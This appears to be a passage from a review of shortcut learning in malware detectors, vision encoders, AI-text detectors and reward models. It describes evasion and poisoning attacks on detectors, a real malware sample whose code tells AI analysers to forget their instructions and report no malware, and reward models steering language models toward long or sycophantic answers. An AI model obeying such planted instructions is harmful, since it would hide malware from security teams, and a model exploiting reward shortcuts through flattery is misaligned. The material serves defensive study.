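An attacker who has found one detector's shortcut may still fail against another that uses different features. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, which used this idea to win the defenders' part of a malware evasion contest organised by Microsoft. PEberus had to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware with at most 1% false positives and decide within five seconds. Attackers then altered 50 malicious Windows programs. They could submit files to each defence but learned only whether it classified them as malicious.

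PEberus flagged a file if any one of its parts did:

- Simple checks looked for tampering, such as data in the unused space between sections, an unusually large overlay or duplicate sections.
- Four classifiers used different versions of the EMBER features, all without the file header.
- A monotone classifier counted short patterns of bytes.
- A set of signatures recognised well-known malware.
- A memory of files already flagged as malware caught new files that closely resembled them.

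PEberus missed 23% of the submitted files that still worked as malware. The second-placed defence missed 58%, and a basic EMBER detector missed 94%. Adding harmless content guided by a search algorithm never worked against PEberus, but 18% of files signed with home-made certificates evaded it.

But one team got all 50 programs through by encrypting the malicious part and placing it inside another program that would unpack it. PEberus never ran the files, so it couldn't inspect the encrypted part. The 23% is an average over five teams' attacks, and a criminal would need only the one that worked. Quiring and colleagues suggest also observing programs as they run, which would be difficult within five seconds.

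False alarms add up when any part of a detector can flag a file on its own. If six classifiers each had a false-positive rate of 1% and erred independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9% of harmless files. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.17% of them, so each would have to miss more malware. Remembering every submitted file might have exposed attackers' attempts to probe the system, but Quiring and colleagues decided against it because they feared too many false positives.

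### Retraining on attacks

Adversarial training adds altered malicious files, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning* (2021) describes the usual procedure for malware, in which researchers attack the detector, collect the altered files that it classifies as benign, retrain the detector on these files and repeat the same attacks. The paper cites earlier studies in which this made spam and malware detectors more robust.

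The worst-case formula takes the maximum over all possible alterations, whereas adversarial training takes it only over those that one attack found. Repeating that attack shows whether the detector has learned to recognise the alterations it produces, but a different attack might still succeed. Incer and colleagues list adversarial training among several defences that later failed against stronger attacks, though the evidence came from images. Retraining also cannot help when malware closely mimics harmless files, as Maiorca and colleagues found with Flash malware.

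The procedure takes extra computing time and may cause more false alarms, as it did in the two-feature example. But it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, and it can cover changes other than additions if the simulated attacks include them.

### Sending unfamiliar files to an analyst

Drift detectors flag files unlike the training data. The main detector is more likely to be wrong about such files, so an analyst can then check them. An attacker may have to make a file look unusual to evade the main detector, so a drift detector might also catch evasion.

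*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this with two drift detectors. One of them, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Training also moves the compressed forms of files in the same class closer together and those of the two classes further apart. CADE flags a file as unfamiliar if its compressed form is unusually far from the centre of both classes.

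Transcendent measures how well a file fits the class the model predicts. The file's credibility is the share of training files in that class that fit no better than it does. Its confidence is 1 minus the same share for the other class, and its score is credibility times confidence. A file with shares of 0.6 for benign and 0.1 for malicious scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A file with shares of 0.05 and 0.02 scores only 0.049, because it fits neither class well.

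The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models. A malicious file counted as a success only if the main classifier classified it as benign and it was not among the files sent to an analyst, usually the 500 most unfamiliar in a month. On Windows programs, the attacker could raise the values of only 17 of 2,381 features. Small changes still evaded the main classifier 78% of the time, and large ones 100%.

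Adding CADE changed which attacks worked best. Larger changes to a file eventually lowered the attacker's overall success, because they produced feature values that CADE's autoencoder had never seen and pushed the file away from the benign centre. Transcendent hindered large changes less because it measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so a strange file far on the benign side can look like a typical benign one.

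Poisoning could backfire in a similar way. When the attack had to fool only the main classifier, 100 poisoned files gave it a success rate of up to 100% on Windows programs. When it also had to get past a drift detector based on an autoencoder, adding more poisoned files sometimes reduced its success. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to distinguish between the poisoned files to reconstruct them. The space near the centre of the benign files is too small for this, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further away.

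Yang and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because they designed each attack to fool either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, never both. An attacker who targeted both could look for changes just large enough to fool the classifier without appearing unusual to the autoencoder. The researchers also altered only the numerical features and did not build working programs.

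The main drawback is the time analysts spend checking files. Checking 500 files covered about 8% of that month's Windows programs and 12% of its Android apps. Checking fewer would save work but make the drift detector easier to evade.

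## Do large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts?

Most of the detectors described so far learned from a single labelled dataset. Developers now often start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a huge general collection of text, code or pictures. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller labelled dataset. With a large language model, they can instead describe the task in a prompt.

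There are good reasons to expect large pretrained models to rely less on shortcuts. Billions of pictures will include plenty of cows on beaches, so grass becomes a less reliable sign of a cow. Pretraining can also make core features easier to extract, which reduces the advantage shortcuts have from being easy to extract themselves. And a model that receives only a prompt can't learn the accidental patterns in a labelled dataset it never trained on. The UNMASK results fit this view, since RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text than BERT, relied on fewer of the tested patterns.

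But some correlations hold across the whole web, pretraining can make shortcut features easier to extract too, and fine-tuning brings the labelled dataset back.

### Traces of the camera

A vision encoder is a pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why these numbers contain information about the camera and the software that processed the picture. They found that people photograph different subjects with different camera settings. In a large web collection, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. These settings leave faint traces in the pixels, which a network can use to help predict the subject.

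More data did not remove this correlation. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the researchers measured a correlation between a picture's class and its JPEG compression settings of 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k also carried more information about the camera and processing, and this information interfered more with recognising objects.

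Those encoders also differed slightly in their training, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They recompressed the ImageNet pictures so that each class tended to have its own compression settings, and trained new networks on the result. The more closely they linked class to compression settings, the more the networks relied on compression. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and better at identifying the camera's make, although the researchers had linked neither to the classes. Networks trained on pictures with captions showed a similar pattern when the link between subject and camera settings varied.

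Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect on recognition by classifying each test picture according to the most similar training pictures. The test picture had the same processing as training pictures of the correct class in one condition, and of the wrong classes in the other. For a network trained on generated pictures, accuracy differed between the conditions by 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, about as much as for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The effect is modest, but an attacker could create the condition that favours the wrong classes by saving a picture differently.

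Changing colours, converting pictures to greyscale and blurring them during training made a network much less sensitive to these traces. These changes also raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic versions of objects from 34.5% to 37.7%. DINOv2, an encoder trained with the same changes and without labels or captions, was already among the least sensitive. So the type of pretraining matters as well as the amount. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much the traces affect other tasks that use these encoders.

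One such task is detecting AI-generated images. Networks that had learned to rely on compression did somewhat better at it than the ordinary network, which averaged only 57.3% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. Sensitivity to faint traces can therefore be useful. But many datasets for this task also contain a compression shortcut, and a detector built on a sensitive encoder would already have the feature it needs to exploit it.

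Fine-tuning can add further shortcuts. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, 2026) fine-tuned four pretrained robot-control models in simulation and then put three to five unrelated objects on the table. On a stacking task, the success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 94% to 61%. When fine-tuning also rewarded the model for attending to the robot and the relevant objects, it succeeded 88% of the time despite the clutter. Objects getting in the robot's way would not explain why changing the model's visual attention recovered most of the loss.

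### Vulnerable code and its repair

*Chasing Shadows* reviews all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two of the 15 reviewers read each paper independently. The reviewers judged spurious correlations to be present in four papers, partly present in one and likely present in 17. Only two of these 22 papers discussed the problem. The reviewers argue that spurious correlations are especially serious in language models, because models with so many parameters can memorise and exploit subtle patterns.

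The main example in *Chasing Shadows* comes from earlier work by Risse and colleagues, who found that language models could not tell vulnerable functions from the same functions after a programmer had repaired them. *Chasing Shadows* did not repeat the experiment. The test is useful because the two versions have nearly the same variable names, length and style, so a model that relies on such features will give both the same answer.

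A model can fail the test without using a shortcut. It may have learned nothing about vulnerabilities, or its input may not have included the repaired lines. *Chasing Shadows* found that about half the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens.

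Pretraining also makes a good score harder to interpret. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a researcher often can't know whether a test is out-of-distribution or whether the model has already seen the answers. In a controlled experiment, adding a fifth of the test set to the fine-tuning data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The researchers then checked whether seven existing models had memorised PrimeVul, one of the datasets, by giving them the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes. No model could complete any of them. This makes leakage less likely for that dataset, though a model can learn from an example without being able to reproduce it.

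### Line breaks as a sign of human writing

Detectors of machine-written text are the best-documented recent case of shortcut learning. Schools and publishers use them to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a document, and many of the detectors are themselves fine-tuned language models.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents, three of which contained abstracts from an online archive of research papers. The human-written abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, about every 76 characters, while the model-generated ones were mostly unbroken blocks. In one collection, checking for a double space was enough to classify 99% of the abstracts correctly.

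A simple classifier with 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, had F1 scores of 0.951 to 0.997 on these three collections, averaged over the two classes. It had no information about which words the abstracts contained. After the researchers gave all the texts the same format, its scores fell to between 0.729 and 0.752.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained language models, and the results depended on how each model splits text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves line breaks, while DeBERTa's discards them.

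| Collection | 27 simple features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa looks far better here, but its average score was 0.333 on four collections without the formatting difference. When the classes are equally large, a detector gets that score by giving every document the same label, because its F1 scores of 0.667 for one class and zero for the other average to 0.333. Although RoBERTa had learned a lot about language in pretraining, it learned to rely on line breaks during fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the formatting difference before fine-tuning, its average score on the four collections rose to 0.652.

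Giving less weight to training examples that a simple model of surface features could already classify made things worse. The simple model classified the archive abstracts correctly with about 99% confidence, so almost every example lost its weight. On one of the three collections, both detectors then gave every document the same label. Defences of this kind learn mainly from the simple model's mistakes, so they need it to misclassify enough examples.

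### Changing the format without changing a word

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested three public detectors that had not been trained on any of these collections. They took machine-written documents that a detector had classified correctly, gave them the formatting of human documents and measured the share that the detector now called human. As a control, they reformatted the same documents in the style of machine-written ones. The difference between the two shares measures reliance on format. If the detector called 55 of 100 documents human after the first change and 5 after the second, its reliance on format would be 50%.

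On the archive abstracts, the result was 42% to 58% for a detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27%, but those figures match the average fall in the detector's score over all machine-written abstracts, including those it had missed. The detector had initially caught only 32% to 44% of these abstracts. An older detector from OpenAI relied less on format. RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that rewrites text, had almost no average change in score.

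Another collection had the opposite pattern, with line breaks in some of the machine-written texts and none of the human ones. In this collection, machine-style formatting reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct answers, compared with 7.9% for human-style formatting. The detector therefore treated line breaks as a sign of a human author, whichever class they came from. Someone could exploit this with an ordinary text editor to pass off generated text as their own.

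Removing line breaks from correctly classified human texts changed at most 2% of the detectors' answers, so this shortcut rarely causes false accusations, though it does help people evade the detectors.

### When the topic changes

False accusations have other causes. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

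| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Combining several benchmarks for training helped but left a large gap. To isolate the effect of topic, the researchers left one of MAGE's ten kinds of text out of training at a time. The detector then labelled most human texts of the missing kind as machine-written, often with near certainty. A school that kept the detector's original threshold would get a false alarm rate far above the 1% in the table.

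These losses don't show which cue the detectors relied on. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that trained detectors, including RoBERTa, did worse than guessing on average when the topic changed, and suggests that they had overfitted to the vocabulary of their training topics. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) provides more direct evidence from texts whose tokens had been shuffled until they had no meaning. Detectors were close to guessing on shuffled texts chosen at random, but could still separate those selected to differ in a particular internal feature. The meaning of that feature reverses when a language model imitates a particular person's style, so a detector that relies on it can be consistently wrong.

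RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with 125 million to 355 million parameters in these experiments. The results show that pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts, but they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

### Whose writing do detectors flag?

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a well-known 2023 experiment that tested seven detectors on essays written by people. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays from an English test for non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. False alarms fell when the researchers had ChatGPT make the non-native essays' vocabulary more like a native speaker's. Simplifying the American essays' vocabulary increased them. The detectors had apparently treated plain, predictable wording as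 a sign of AI writing.

The two groups of essays also differed in topic and in the age of the writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided these differences by comparing 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing service that employs one of the researchers. For documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly had human authors, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%.

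| Detector | False-positive rate before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made some detectors more likely to label documents as machine-written and others less likely, so the detectors don't all associate the same style with human writing. Since the edits didn't change who wrote the documents, these detectors must respond to style to some extent. But for six of the 13, the shift was too small to matter in practice.

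The very high and very low rates are less informative. A detector that flags every document may have a badly chosen threshold, and one that flags almost none may also miss most machine-written text. However, Binoculars suggests that a detector can avoid wrongly flagging non-native writers' work. It compares how predictable a text is to two language models and isn't trained on labelled examples.

The evidence is thinner for autistic writers, some of whom have reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant but small. The researchers inferred who was autistic mainly from the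 choice of forum, and results from one outdated detector can't show how current ones behave.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A security team can also ask a general language model whether a file is malicious. This avoids fine-tuning on a skewed malware dataset, but it allows a different attack, in which the file contains instructions for the model. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program of this kind that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in June 2025. Its code included a message telling AI models to forget their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis without following the message.

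The attack resembles the Cylance bypass in that both added text that did nothing when the program ran. The video-game text in the Cylance bypass worked because the detector had learned to associate such text with harmless files. A hidden instruction can work even if the model has never seen a harmless file containing similar words, because developers train language models to follow instructions and the models do not reliably distinguish their user's commands from the material they are examining.

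An intervention test could show whether the model is obeying the message or relying on a shortcut. Rewriting the message in different words, or in another language, should preserve its effect if the model is obeying it, but would probably weaken a shortcut that depends on particular words. Keeping the words but turning the command into a harmless quotation should weaken the effect if the model is obeying the message, but preserve it if the model is relying on those words.

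Balanced training data can remove a spurious correlation, but it doesn't teach a model whose instructions to follow. A monotone classifier, which can't follow instructions, would resist both added text that exploits a spurious correlation and added text that contains instructions.

One failed attempt against two models from early 2025 is little evidence that language models are safe malware analysts. Check Point Research thought the message was crude and expected more sophisticated ones. Results can also change between versions of a model. *Chasing Shadows* tested three versions of GPT-4 on detecting hateful posts, and the versions found 82%, 41% and 62% of the posts. A team that has tested one version for shortcuts or hidden instructions would have to test the next one too.

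### Reward models and their shortcuts

Shortcuts can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. To make a language model more helpful, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They then train a reward model, usually a pretrained language model itself, to score answers so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Next, they train the language model to produce answers that score well, by maximising

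average score − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the penalty for moving. This has much the same form as the attack by Biggio and colleagues, which searched for the input with the most favourable score while limiting the size of the change. Here the training algorithm does the searching, so it can find the reward model's shortcuts without any human attacker.

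Length is the best-known shortcut in reward models. Suppose people usually preferred the longer answer because it was more thorough, and the reward model learned to score an answer as 4 × its accuracy plus 0.5 for every hundred words. A 200-word answer with an accuracy of 0.9 scores 3.6 + 1.0 = 4.6. A 600-word answer with an accuracy of 0.6 scores 2.4 + 3.0 = 5.4. The reward model predicts that 69% of people would prefer the second, and training pushes the language model towards long, less accurate answers.

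Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat this as shortcut learning and add two other shortcuts, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them). In an ordinary reward model, scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with the other two.

Their method, PRISM, measures such features for each answer. A program calculates its length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. PRISM adds a penalty for any correlation between these features and the reward, and requires a slightly larger difference in reward when two answers have similar features. The researchers report that this brought the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero.

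The gain in accuracy was smaller. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, PRISM averaged 87.8%. The paper reports an average of 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, but the ordinary model's four category scores average 84.7%, so the improvement is about three percentage points.

RM-Bench is a harder test because it varies the style of the answers. The table compares PRISM with three of the 12 other reward models in the study.

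| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (Qwen2-7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 34.5% means that something in the hard pairs leads the reward model towards the worse answer. Nine of the 12 other models also scored below 50% on these pairs, as did PRISM. PRISM had the highest overall average, 71.0% against 70.1% for the runner-up, but its published scores are inconsistent. They average 71.3% by difficulty and 73.1% by subject, whereas the two averages agree for the other models in the table.

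A correlation near zero may not be the right goal either. Some questions need a long answer, so a reward model that ignores length could lose useful information. GPT-4o also rated helpfulness, which is hard to call spurious when the purpose is to make answers more helpful. PRISM also penalises only the features its developers chose to measure, so the training algorithm can still exploit shortcuts they did not measure.
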